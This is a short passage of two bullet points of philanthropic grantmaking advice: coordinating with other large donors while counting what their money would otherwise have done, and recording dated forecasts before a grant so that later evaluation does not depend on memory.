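- Agree with other large donors on who will pay, and count what their money would otherwise have done.
- Record the forecast and its date before making the grant, so that a later evaluation doesn't depend on memory.
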